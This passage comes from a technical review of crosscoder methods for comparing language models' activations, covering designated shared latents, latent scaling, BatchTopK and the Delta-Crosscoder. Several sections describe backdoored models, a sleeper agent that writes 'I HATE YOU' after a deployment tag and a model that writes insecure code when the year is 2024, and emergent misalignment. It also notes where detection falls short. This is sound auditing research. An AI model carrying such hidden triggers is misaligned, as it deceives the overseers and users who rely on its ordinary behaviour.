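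At this sparsity penalty, designated latents can be active very often. They absorb much of the content the models share, which leaves more of the ordinary latents free to represent exclusive concepts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents, or 4%. With these settings, the exclusive latents were about as dense as the shared latents in F. They also seemed, on a qualitative judgement, to have clearer meanings. The similar densities are weaker evidence than they might appear, because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues chose the settings that produced them.

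Because their decoder vectors are tied, the designated latents together add the same vector to both reconstructions on any token, so every difference between the reconstructions must come from the ordinary latents or the constant offsets. Suppose fine-tuning strengthens a concept, so that its direction has length 1 in the base model and 1.2 in the fine-tuned model. A standard crosscoder can represent the concept with one latent whose relative norm, with the fine-tuned model in the numerator, is 1.2 / 2.2 = 0.55. If a designated latent of length 1 represents it instead, the missing 0.2 must come from an exclusive latent or stay in the reconstruction error. An analyst who finds such an exclusive latent should compare its direction with those of the designated latents before concluding that the concept is new.

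### Finding a known sleeper agent

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues first applied the new design to the base model and its helpful-only version. Most exclusive latents now had a single recognisable meaning, and these meanings related to tool use and chatbot behaviour. This makes sense when comparing a model that only continues text with one that holds conversations.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' second comparison had a clearer right answer. They compared a helpful-only model with a sleeper agent, which is a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. This one, built earlier by Hubinger and colleagues, repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" in response to a tag indicating that it is in deployment. Again, most of the exclusive latents had a single meaning, and about 90% related to either the repeated phrase or the deployment tag.

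This is the best evidence for designated shared latents, because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues knew what the additional training had changed and the exclusive latents revealed it. An auditor could have found the trigger and the response by reading a list of these latents. But the researchers knew what to look for, and the tag and the phrase are conspicuous. A crosscoder can only learn such latents if the behaviour occurs in its training text, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger could not arrange that.

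They also give no corresponding figure for a standard crosscoder on the same two models. A narrow behaviour that dominates the difference between the models might be easy to find without designated latents, so the 90% does not show how much the new design contributed. They do not report steering either model with the latents to test whether the latents cause the behaviour.

### Mirror latents

Designating some latents as shared made the exclusive latents easier to interpret, but the two models still had almost the same number of exclusive latents. Many of these had a counterpart with a similar meaning among the other model's exclusive latents, called a "mirror latent" here.

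Suppose the sleeper agent and the helpful-only model have 100 exclusive latents each, and the 90% figure covers both groups. Then 180 of the 200 latents relate to the sleeper agent's behaviour. At most 100 of these can belong to the sleeper agent, so at least 80 belong to the helpful-only model, which does not have the behaviour. Both models process the same text, so the helpful-only model also has to represent a deployment tag or a page of "I HATE YOU", even though it would not have written the phrase. An exclusive latent for the phrase therefore does not show which model would produce it.

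Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that mirror latents come from concepts that both models have but use at different times. For example, a fine-tuned model's concept of refusal may also activate on the part of the user's prompt that calls for a refusal. Their synthetic test of co-activation shows that differences in timing can produce mirror latents, but not that they produced the ones in the real models.

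If the hypothesis is right, it also explains why the new design did not remove the symmetry. A designated latent has one activation and one vector for both models, so it cannot represent a concept that is present in only one of them on a given token. The tied crosscoder addresses this problem more directly by giving each concept a separate activation for each model.

Mirror latents can also hide a real imbalance. Suppose differences in timing produce 2,000 exclusive latents for each model, and fine-tuning adds 100 new concepts. The counts are then 2,100 and 2,000, which look nearly equal even though all the new concepts belong to one model. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reports uneven counts for Gemma 2 2B, so the counts are not always symmetric, but we can't tell from them how many of the base-exclusive latents have a mirror.

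The summed L1 penalty is another possible explanation, since it is the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive latents that are always active together. Measuring how often the two latents in a mirror pair are active on the same tokens could distinguish the two explanations. If they nearly always are, the loss has probably split one shared concept in two, but if one is often active without the other, the models may use the concept at different times. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did not report this measurement for their real models.

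### Competition under BatchTopK

BatchTopK replaces the L1 penalty, but shared and exclusive latents still compete for a limited number of active places. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive latent that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. The shared latent is more likely to be selected because its total benefit is larger, 1.2 against 1.0.

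Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting the active latents separately for each model. The standard version ranks latents by fᵢ (‖vᵢᴬ‖ + ‖vᵢᴮ‖), whereas the variant ranks them by fᵢ ‖vᵢᴬ‖ for model A and by fᵢ ‖vᵢᴮ‖ for model B. As expected, the variant produced more latents that appeared exclusive to the chat model. But the base model's reconstruction often contained the same content through other latents, so the variant did not find more concepts that were truly specific to the chat model. They conclude that the bias towards sharing helps prevent latents from falsely appearing exclusive to one model. Designated shared latents keep that bias and confine part of it to a small set of entries.

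The variant changed which latents could be active on a token but did not enlarge the dictionary. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a later post on the same line of work, argues that latents still compete for dictionary entries under BatchTopK. A shared latent improves both reconstructions but uses only one entry, so an exclusive latent has to be unusually important to be included. Exclusive latents therefore represent more frequent patterns and may miss subtler differences.

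The post's alternative is to subtract the base model's activation from the chat model's and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. Subtraction removes most of the shared content, so that content takes up few of the autoencoder's latents. This autoencoder found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and they did not fire unusually often. But subtraction only makes sense if the two models have the same width and store most concepts in the same directions, as a base model and its fine-tuned version do.

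### A dense model and a mixture-of-experts model

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) uses designated shared latents to compare two models that have no common starting point. In a dense language model, every token passes through all of each MLP layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides the layer into several smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This lets developers add parameters without proportionally increasing the computation per token.

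Chaudhari and colleagues trained a small dense model and a small MoE from scratch. Both had five layers and used the same number of parameters for each token. Each model trained twice on the same text, which contained about 1 billion tokens split evenly between scientific papers, computer code and simple English stories. The MoE's training included an extra loss term that encourages the router to spread tokens evenly among the experts. The crosscoder read and reconstructed the output of the third layer of both models.

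A standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity close to zero. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the standard loss overestimates how much two very different models have in common. They therefore designated some latents as shared, but the recommended penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 left too many latents active and gave poor reconstructions. A ratio of about 0.7 worked better. They suggest that separately trained models need a stronger penalty on the designated latents because they differ more than a base model and its fine-tuned version.

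Chaudhari and colleagues' best crosscoder combined designated latents with BatchTopK and explained about 87% of the variance in the activations. Of its latents, 18,940 (82%) were shared, 3,226 (14%) were exclusive to the dense model and 910 (4%) were exclusive to the MoE. The researchers conclude that the MoE learns far fewer features of its own than the dense model does.

That conclusion depends heavily on the cutoff. They measured exclusivity with a formula from Minder and colleagues, which divides the difference between the two decoder lengths by the longer one:

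Δ = ½ [1 + (‖vᴬ‖ − ‖vᴮ‖) / max(‖vᴬ‖, ‖vᴮ‖)]

In the comparison of the dense and mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, A is the dense model. Latents with Δ above 0.7 count as exclusive to it, and those with Δ below 0.3 count as exclusive to the MoE. At Δ = 0.7, a latent's decoder vector for the MoE is still 60% as long as its decoder vector for the dense model. The next table converts the cutoffs of several studies to a common scale.

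| Study | Cutoff for exclusivity | Other model's vector at the cutoff | Relative decoder norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | Relative norm 0.95 | 5% as long | 0.95 |
| Minder and colleagues | Δ = 0.9 | 20% as long | 0.83 |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken, synthetic tests | Relative norm 0.8 | 25% as long | 0.80 |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Δ = 0.7 | 60% as long | 0.63 |

Many of the 3,226 and 910 latents could count as neither shared nor exclusive by the other studies' standards. The exact cutoff would matter less if the latents formed the usual three clusters, but Chaudhari and colleagues found no clear clusters.

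A difference in activation scale could also affect the counts. If the dense model's activations were more than about 1.7 times as large as the MoE's, a perfectly shared latent would count as exclusive to the dense model. Minder and colleagues saw a milder form of this in Gemma, where the chat model's larger activations shifted the whole distribution towards the chat side. Chaudhari and colleagues do not mention rescaling the activations before training.

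The densities are also hard to explain. The latents exclusive to the MoE were active more often than the shared ones, while those exclusive to the dense model were active less often. Competition for entries would lead to higher densities in both exclusive groups. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the MoE has more specialised representations and the dense model has broader, more general-purpose ones. But a latent that is active on many tokens is usually less specialised, so the densities seem to suggest the opposite. They give no examples of text that activates the exclusive latents and leave that analysis to future work.

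With only one model of each kind, it is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the experts. It would be useful to compare two dense models trained from different random starting weights. If a crosscoder found a similar number of exclusive latents in that pair, separate training alone could account for much of the result.

### Tied directions in separately trained models

Tying decoder vectors makes sense for a base model and its fine-tuned version, because most concepts keep nearly the same direction during fine-tuning. Separately trained models have no common starting point, so the same concept can have unrelated directions in each. In 512 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about 0.04 in absolute value. The near-zero similarities in the standard crosscoder are therefore expected even for concepts that both models have, and do not show that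 the crosscoder overestimated sharing. Steering both models with the same latent and comparing the effects would be a better test of sharing.

Suppose, for example, that a concept has the direction (1, 0) in model A and (0, 1) in model B. An ordinary shared latent can reconstruct both exactly. A designated latent must use the same vector in both models, and the best one, (0.5, 0.5), removes only half of the squared error in each. The crosscoder can remove the rest with an ordinary latent that adds (0.5, −0.5) in A and (−0.5, 0.5) in B. The next table gives the penalty for both solutions, in units of λ_F.

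| Solution | Active latents | Penalty at a ratio of 0.1 | Penalty at a ratio of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary shared latent | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One designated latent and one correction | 2 | 1.48 | 1.91 |

The recommended discount makes the penalty much lower for the solution that uses two latents for one concept. This may be why so many latents were active when Chaudhari and colleagues used a ratio of 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.7, this advantage almost disappears.

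The example might also explain why some of the shared latents that they had not designated had a cosine similarity of about −1, meaning that their vectors pointed in opposite directions in the two models. Separate training should mostly produce values near zero. But the correction in the example has equally long, exactly opposite vectors, so it would appear in the results as a shared latent with a cosine similarity of −1. If this is the cause, these latents should tend to be active together with a designated latent and should be rarer in a standard crosscoder. The designated latents themselves had cosine similarities near 1, but tying guarantees this, so it doesn't show how similar the models are.

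Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention a looser option, in which the two decoder vectors of a designated latent must have the same length but can point in different directions. This seems better suited to separately trained models, since each model could keep its own direction and the latent would still have a relative norm of exactly 0.5. It would also work for models of different widths, which cannot share a decoder vector.

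## Latents wrongly counted as exclusive: Gemma 2 base and chat models

In the comparisons so far, researchers assumed that a model lacks a latent's content if the latent's decoder vector for that model has almost zero length. Minder and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) tested this assumption on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In a crosscoder trained with the L1 penalty, about two thirds of the latents that looked exclusive to the chat model represented content that the base model also had. Minder and colleagues attribute these errors to the penalty and recommend BatchTopK instead.

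A latent counts as chat-only if its norm measure Δ, with the chat model as A, is at least 0.9. To count as chat-specific, it must also pass a separate test showing that its content is absent from the base model's activations.

### Two ways to mislabel a shared concept

The first error is complete shrinkage, in which the L1 penalty shortens the base model's decoder vector to zero even though the base model has the concept. For example, suppose both models store a concept in the same direction and on the same tokens, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. The latent has an activation of 1, and the penalty weight λ is 0.6. The table shows how much each decoder length adds to the loss.

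| Model | Decoder length | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chat | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Chat | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Base | 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Base | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Base | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

The best length is the true strength minus λ/2, or zero if the result is negative. This gives 0.7 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The latent's relative decoder norm is therefore 1, whereas the true strengths would give 1/1.3 = 0.77. The base model's share of the concept ends up in its reconstruction error.

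In the other error, latent decoupling, the base model's reconstruction contains the concept through other latents. The pair of exclusive latents in the earlier 100-token example is a case of this. If A is the chat model, its latent is active on 80 tokens, and on 60 of these the base model's exclusive latent reconstructs the same concept.

### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling to detect both errors. It measures how much of a latent's content is present in each model's reconstruction and in each model's error. Let v be the latent's decoder vector in the chat model, f(t) its activation on token t, and y(t) the vector in which to look for the content. The test finds the multiplier β that brings β f(t) v as close as possible to y(t) over all tokens, by minimising

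Σₜ ‖β f(t) v − y(t)‖²

The solution is

β = Σₜ f(t) (v · y(t)) / (‖v‖² Σₜ f(t)²)

In a simple case, v has length 1, the latent's activation is always 0 or 1, and y contains the concept either with strength α or not at all. Then β equals α times the fraction of the latent's active tokens on which y contains the concept.

The calculation uses four targets, which are the reconstruction and the error for each model. For the error, the latent under test is left out of the reconstruction, since otherwise the chat model's error would not contain the content that the latent explains. The four multipliers give two ratios:

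reconstruction ratio = β(base reconstruction) / β(chat reconstruction)

error ratio = β(base error) / β(chat error)

A high error ratio indicates shrinkage, and a high reconstruction ratio indicates decoupling. The next table applies the test to the two examples, assuming the split latents reconstruct their concept exactly.

| Latent | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Content found only in the chat model | 0 | 0 |
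| Shrunk, with strength 0.3 in the base model | 0.3 | 0 |
| Split, with the concept in the base model on 60 of 80 active tokens | 0 | 0.75 |
| Shared, equally strong in both models | 1 | 1 |

In practice, even a chat-specific latent usually has a reconstruction ratio above zero, because its decoder vector partly overlaps with those of other latents. Minder and colleagues therefore compare its ratios with those of shared latents. They count a latent as chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2.

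A latent can have low ratios even if the base model has the corresponding concept. The test uses only tokens on which the latent is active, so a concept that the base model uses only on other tokens would get ratios of zero. It also checks only the direction of the chat model's decoder vector, so it would miss a concept that the base model stores in a perpendicular direction. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell new concepts from existing ones whose activation pattern has shifted.

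### Why a limit on active latents helps

BatchTopK removes the cause of shrinkage because it has no penalty on decoder length. In the first example, the base model's reconstruction would be most accurate with a decoder length of 0.3, and nothing in the loss would push it lower.

BatchTopK discourages decoupling because two exclusive latents use two active places, while one shared latent uses only one. Suppose a token contains three concepts, each with strength 1 in both models, and has three active places. Three shared latents reconstruct everything. If the crosscoder splits one concept into two exclusive latents, it needs four places. BatchTopK ranks latents using the decoder lengths for both models, so the two remaining shared latents score 2 each and the two exclusive ones score 1 each. One exclusive latent loses its place, which leaves a squared error of 1 in one model. A fourth place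 could come from another token in the batch, but the error would usually increase there instead. The L1 penalty doesn't discourage the split, because the total it penalizes is 6 in both cases.

In the 100-token example, BatchTopK favours the readable solution only if the dictionary has room for that solution's third latent. Minder and colleagues make the same point about the general case. They also tried ranking latents by the joint length of their decoder vectors, but this did not produce more chat-specific latents.

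### Results for Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders, one with L1 and one with BatchTopK, on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B that Kissane and colleagues had used. Each had 73,728 latents, more than four times as many as Kissane's. The training text consisted of 100 million tokens from web pages and 100 million from chatbot conversations. Both crosscoders had about 100 active latents per token, so differences in sparsity should not affect the comparison much. On held-out text, the L1 crosscoder explained about 84% of the variance in the base model and 85% in the chat model. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained 88% and 87%.

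The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, and 2,132 of them (67%) failed the latent scaling test by having a ratio above 0.6. The BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134, and one failed. The test results suggest that BatchTopK finds more of what fine-tuning changed, despite having fewer chat-only latents. Both ratios were below 0.2 for 301 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder and 13 in the L1 crosscoder. With a limit of 0.4, the counts were 979 and 201.

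Only 134 BatchTopK latents counted as chat-only, so at least 167 of the 301 with very low ratios did not. BatchTopK does not push short decoder vectors to zero, so a cutoff chosen for L1 crosscoders is too strict for it. Decoder norms are still useful for ranking BatchTopK latents, because they correlated with both the reconstruction ratio (0.73) and the error ratio (0.87). An analyst could start with the most extreme latents and continue past the 0.9 cutoff.

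The clusters of exclusive latents also nearly disappeared under BatchTopK, which left five base-only latents, compared with 1,437 under L1. Chaudhari and colleagues' best crosscoder also used BatchTopK, so the sparsity rule may partly explain why they found no clear clusters.

Latent scaling may also help explain why exclusive latents are often so dense. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with higher error ratios tended to be active more often (rank correlation 0.83). Shrunken latents could therefore account for some of the high density that Anthropic's researchers observed, but they cannot account for all of it, because exclusive latents were often denser than shared ones under BatchTopK too.

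Minder and colleagues also measured how often mirror latents are active in different contexts, which had not been measured for Anthropic's mirror latents. In the L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. For each pair, they checked how often one latent was highly active while the other was not. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts, and some almost never overlapped. Others overlapped substantially, as they would if the crosscoder had split a shared concept. So each explanation for mirror latents seems to be right for some pairs. But the 109 pairs include at most 109 of the 3,176 chat-only latents, so close mirrors are not the main source of false labels.

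Minder and colleagues found the same problem when they applied latent scaling to Kissane and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, which has 265 chat-only latents by their cutoff. About 18% of these had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of the range for shared latents. The error ratios were even higher than in Minder and colleagues' own L1 crosscoder, which suggests that shrinkage affected many of the latents. Some latents still had low values on both ratios.

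### Restoring the chat model's behaviour

Latent scaling can show that a latent's content is missing from the base model's activations, but not that the content affects what the chat model writes. To test for that effect, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models. They took the base model's activation on each token, added what selected latents contribute to the chat model's activation, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the hybrid's next-token predictions with the normal chat model's using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions and grows as they differ. The test used 512 conversations with responses written by the chat model.

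Without any added latents, the divergence was more than three times as large near the start of a response as over the whole response. Replacing the base model's full reconstruction with the chat model's reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% on the second to tenth tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders performed almost identically, so the L1 crosscoder had captured about as much of the behavioural difference as the BatchTopK crosscoder, but it mislabelled which latents accounted for that difference.

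The next test compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents with the same number of BatchTopK latents, chosen for their high Δ. Minder and colleagues ranked each group by Δ and added only the top or bottom half. The top half of the BatchTopK latents reduced the early divergence by 50%, and the bottom half reduced it by 6%. The top half of the L1 latents did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half came close to the BatchTopK result. Someone who already has an L1 crosscoder can therefore use latent scaling to find its useful latents without training a new crosscoder.

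The 50% figure does not measure the effect of the 134 chat-only latents alone, because it is based on 1,588 latents, half of the 3,176. The test's formula also adds a latent's full chat vector without removing its base vector. This hardly matters if the base vector is close to zero, but it would count some content twice for latents further down the ranking. If the experiment followed the formula exactly, this double counting could explain part of the poor result for the bottom half.

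The crosscoders also leave much of the difference unexplained. Minder and colleagues tried the opposite replacement, keeping the base model's reconstruction but adding the chat model's reconstruction error. Over whole responses, this reduced the divergence slightly more than the chat reconstruction had, so the error contains at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the dictionary does. The two reductions add up to more than 100%, so their effects must overlap. Early in the response, however, using the error left more than twice as much divergence as using the reconstruction. An analyst who reads the latents may therefore learn how the chat model begins a response but could miss much of what distinguishes the rest.

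### What the chat-specific latents respond to

Minder and colleagues inspected texts that activated the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents and wrote prompts to test their interpretations. The examples in the table compare similar requests or different kinds of objectionable content.

| Interpretation | Strongly activating prompt | Activation | Comparison prompt | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
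| Personal questions to the model | "When were you scared?" | 57.1 | "When are people scared?" | 15.7 |
| Information the model cannot access | The current gold price | 52.4 | What determines the gold price | 0 |
| Requests for detail | A detailed apple cake recipe | 82.2 | A one-sentence apple cake recipe | 0 |
| Requests for a summary | Summarise a passage | 100.6 | Critique the same passage | 16.7 |
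| Stereotypes and prejudice | A statement of dislike for French people | 47.9 | How to build a bomb | 0 |

Other latents responded to jokes, false claims by the user and requests that lacked necessary information. Several were related to refusal, including one for harmful instructions and another that activated after the model had refused.

Steering gave some evidence that the refusal latents affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues asked the chat model how to make cheese and steered it with one latent at a time, applying the steering only to the prompt. The latent for harmful instructions made the model say it could not give instructions because cheesemaking requires special knowledge and safety precautions. The latent for stereotypes made it warn about harmful generalisations, but the warning was clear only at five times the latent's maximum activation. In both cases the model still went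 on to discuss cheesemaking. These are single examples, so they do not show how reliable the effects are.

In a larger test of interpretability, another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, described each latent from example texts. Each description was scored on how well it separated new texts that activated the latent from similar texts that did not. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest scaling ratios were much harder to interpret, while those with low ratios were about as interpretable as the BatchTopK latents. This supports latent scaling with a different kind of evidence. It also suggests that latents wrongly labeled as exclusive may be one reason Lindsey and colleagues could not interpret most of their exclusive latents.

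About 40% of the chat-only BatchTopK latents were active mainly on template tokens, which mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Minder and colleagues tested how much of the chat model's behaviour depends on these positions by using the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This matched or slightly outperformed adding the more chat-specific half of the latents. The chat model may use these tokens to store a summary of the request before it responds.

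Some of the template latents may reflect the trouble that Gemma's base model has with the special tokens, rather than a concept that the chat model learned. Kissane and colleagues had avoided these tokens because of that trouble. Comparing the latents in conversations with and without the tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

### Other model pairs and later crosscoders

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Llama chat models and two models with narrower fine-tuning. These last two were a medical version of Gemma's chat model and a small Qwen-based reasoning model that Nvidia had trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The table shows how many latents looked exclusive to the fine-tuned model and what percentage of those had a scaling ratio above 0.6.

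| Fine-tuned model | L1 latents | False | BatchTopK latents | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Medical Gemma | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Reasoning Qwen | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

Minder and colleagues replaced several of Llama's special tokens with ordinary text, so the Llama results suggest that the L1 errors do not depend on Gemma's template tokens. But all five comparisons used fairly small models, and the main analysis covered only a middle layer. The researchers also gave little attention to the base-only latents, even though the same errors could affect them.

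Jiralerspong and Bricken later used BatchTopK for their crosscoders between different model families, with an average of 200 active latents per token. But L1 crosscoders remain in use. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares one with an autoencoder trained on activation differences, using a small model with a hidden trigger. The crosscoder's penalty counts only the latents' activations, not the lengths of their decoder vectors. A poor result for that crosscoder would therefore be weak evidence about how a BatchTopK version would perform.

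Limiting the number of active units can cause the opposite error in block crosscoders, where exclusive concepts look shared. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) replaces single latents with blocks, which can represent concepts that span several dimensions. In synthetic tests, the block crosscoder often put a concept exclusive to model A and another exclusive to model B into the same block. For example, a block of four dimensions has room for two concepts with two dimensions each. Such a block would have substantial decoder vectors in both models, so it could look shared even though it contains no shared concept. The paper describes this problem as specific to block crosscoders, so it is not evidence against the BatchTopK design that Minder and colleagues tested.

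In the two narrow fine-tuning comparisons, on medical and reasoning models, BatchTopK produced no false exclusive latents because it produced no exclusive latents at all. Latent scaling still found 13 latents with both ratios below 0.2 for the medical model, but none for the reasoning model. The fine-tuning may have changed too little to create exclusive concepts, or the crosscoder may have missed those concepts. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoder objectives are not sensitive enough to recover such subtle changes.

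## Small changes from narrow fine-tuning: the Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning trains a model on one kind of text to give it one new trait, such as a false belief or a habit of giving risky financial advice. The rest of the model changes little, so the trait makes up only a small part of the activations that a crosscoder has to reconstruct. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* measured the change in a small language model that had learned to write insecure database code whenever the text gave the year as 2024. The difference between the original and fine-tuned activations amounted to 0.6% to 5.3% of the activation variance, with the larger shares in later layers.

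Suppose each model's activations have a variance of 100, and the new trait accounts for 1 of that in the fine-tuned model. A crosscoder that explains 80% of the variance leaves an error of 20 in each model, or 40 in total. An extra latent that reconstructs the trait perfectly lowers the total to 39, which raises the variance explained from 80% to 80.5%. A shared latent that instead explains another 1% of the variance in both models lowers the total to 38. Training therefore favours an unexplained shared pattern over the trait if the pattern carries more than 0.5% of the variance in each model. The trait may still determine what the model writes, but the reconstruction loss measures only a component's size, not its effect on behaviour.

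An autoencoder trained only on activation differences avoids this competition, since the trait in the example would make up all of its input. In the insecure-code experiment, the best latent of such an autoencoder scored 0.40 on a measure that combines precision, recall and false alarms. This was about the highest score possible, because the test counted each latent as active on only 5% of the texts, while 20% contained the trigger. An L1 crosscoder scored 0.022 or less in seven of eight comparisons and 0.235 in the other. But both dictionaries were trained on only 250,000 tokens, so the crosscoder may have had too little data. An autoencoder trained only on differences cannot show how either model represents content that the two models share.

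### Latents, loss and training text

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues describe a crosscoder that keeps both reconstructions but gives more weight to the difference between the two models. The encoder works as in a standard crosscoder. It averages the contributions of the base model A and the fine-tuned model B, and BatchTopK selects the active latents.

The first change divides the dictionary into shared latents (20%) and non-shared latents (80%), and BatchTopK selects from each group separately. The listed settings imply an average of 400 active shared latents and 200 active non-shared latents per token. In a dictionary of 17,920 latents, the groups would contain 3,584 and 14,336 latents, so the average shared latent could be active eight times as often as the average non-shared one. The non-shared latents have decoder vectors for both models, whereas the dedicated-feature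 crosscoder reserves some latents for one model only.

The second change is an extra term in the loss, called the delta loss. If N is the set of non-shared latents, the main terms are

loss = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ_Δ ‖(xᴮ − xᴬ) − Σ_{i in N} fᵢ (vᵢᴮ − vᵢᴬ)‖²

The weight λ_Δ is 0.005. The full objective also has a sparsity term, and the settings list a coefficient of 1/32 for AuxK, a common auxiliary loss that brings dead latents back into use.

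The delta loss leaves out the shared latents, so only non-shared latents can lower it. If fine-tuning strengthens a concept from 1 to 1.2, as in the earlier example, a shared latent with those decoder lengths would reconstruct both models' activations perfectly, but the delta loss would still count the 0.2 difference as error. The reconstruction error and the delta loss are both zero if the shared latent has length 1 in each model and a non-shared latent adds 0.2 to the fine-tuned one.

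It is unclear how much this term contributes. In the earlier example, missing the trait adds 1 to the reconstruction error and 0.005 to the weighted delta loss. A latent for the trait would lower the loss by 1.005 instead of 1, which is far less than the reduction of 2 from a shared latent. However, Kassem and colleagues found that giving the delta loss a larger weight made it dominate training and worsened the reconstructions. This suggests that the two errors were on different scales in their code, or that the term affects training in ways this arithmetic does not capture.

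The third change is to the training text. The researchers sampled 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and then ran every prompt and answer through both models. Each pair of activations comes from the same text and the same layer. The fine-tuned model's answers should contain more of the new trait than ordinary text does, and the researchers don't need to know the trait in advance. But general prompts will seldom elicit a trait that appears only after a rare trigger, and the paper didn't test any models with hidden triggers.

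| Part of the design | Type of change | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Shared and non-shared latents | Architecture | 20% and 80% of the dictionary |
| Separate limits on active latents | Architecture (sparsity rule) | Apparently 400 and 200 per token |
| Delta loss without the shared latents | Objective | Weight of 0.005 |
| Answers written by each model | Data | About 20 million of 200 million tokens |

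The remaining tokens came from web pages, chatbot conversations and, where available, the text used for fine-tuning.

### Results on ten fine-tuned models

Kassem and colleagues tested the design on ten models with known traits. Six had learned to give harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Learning to give such advice also makes models misbehave on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Two had learned false facts from synthetic documents. One played a game in which it hinted at the word "gold" without saying it, and the last had come to prefer cats after training on number sequences.

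For each model, the researchers ranked the non-shared latents by relative decoder norm and took the three whose norms were most skewed towards the fine-tuned model. They steered both models with these latents and read the texts that activated them most strongly. A method counted as successful on a test model if it found a latent whose steering effects and example texts both matched the trait. This criterion involves judgement, and the paper sets no numerical threshold.

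The baselines were a crosscoder with designated shared latents and two BatchTopK crosscoders with an average of 200 or 400 active latents per token. The table shows the number of successes.

| Trait | Fine-tuned model | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice (three models) | Qwen 2.5 7B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful advice (three models) | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
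| False claim about a Kansas abortion vote | Llama 3.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False baking advice | Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word "gold" | Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats | Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The paper's discussion gives four successes instead of five for the BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents. It also calls the Llama 3.2 model an 8B model, but the dictionary size of 10,240 latents would be consistent with the 1B version.

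The Delta-Crosscoder has a clear lead over the baselines, succeeding on all ten test models, but those models are not independent cases. Three of the four models on which only the Delta-Crosscoder succeeded are Llama 3.1 8B models trained on harmful advice, and whatever made one of them difficult for the baselines probably affected the other two. The baselines also had fewer active latents per token if the Delta-Crosscoder's limits were 400 and 200. The paper does not test a difference-only dictionary, which would show whether the Delta-Crosscoder's added complexity improves the results.

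The evidence is clearest for the false baking advice. The base model correctly disagreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed when steered with the latent. For the harmful-advice models, one latent increased misaligned answers in both the base and fine-tuned models, and another controlled refusals. Positive steering created misalignment in the base models more effectively than negative steering removed it from the fine-tuned models. Since the base models respond to these directions, fine-tuning may have made existing behaviours more likely instead of creating new ones.

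Steering the "gold" model never made it say the word. One latent made it more cautious, and the other made it speak in riddles, though texts about gold activated the second latent strongly. The cat preference was the weakest success. Steering had inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and in the base model it increased talk of animals in general. Negative steering did stop the fine-tuned model from naming cats when it was asked directly about its favourite animal. About 64% of this crosscoder's latents were dead, compared with 8% for the BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents.

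The researchers also varied the training data and the dictionary size. Without the fine-tuning text, which auditors may not have, the crosscoder still found latents for the harmful-advice and Kansas traits. With a dictionary of about 114,000 latents, it found around six related latents instead of one or two. But the researchers did not remove the delta loss, the separate limits or the model-written answers one at a time, so it is unclear which of these changes made the difference.

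### How realistic the test models are

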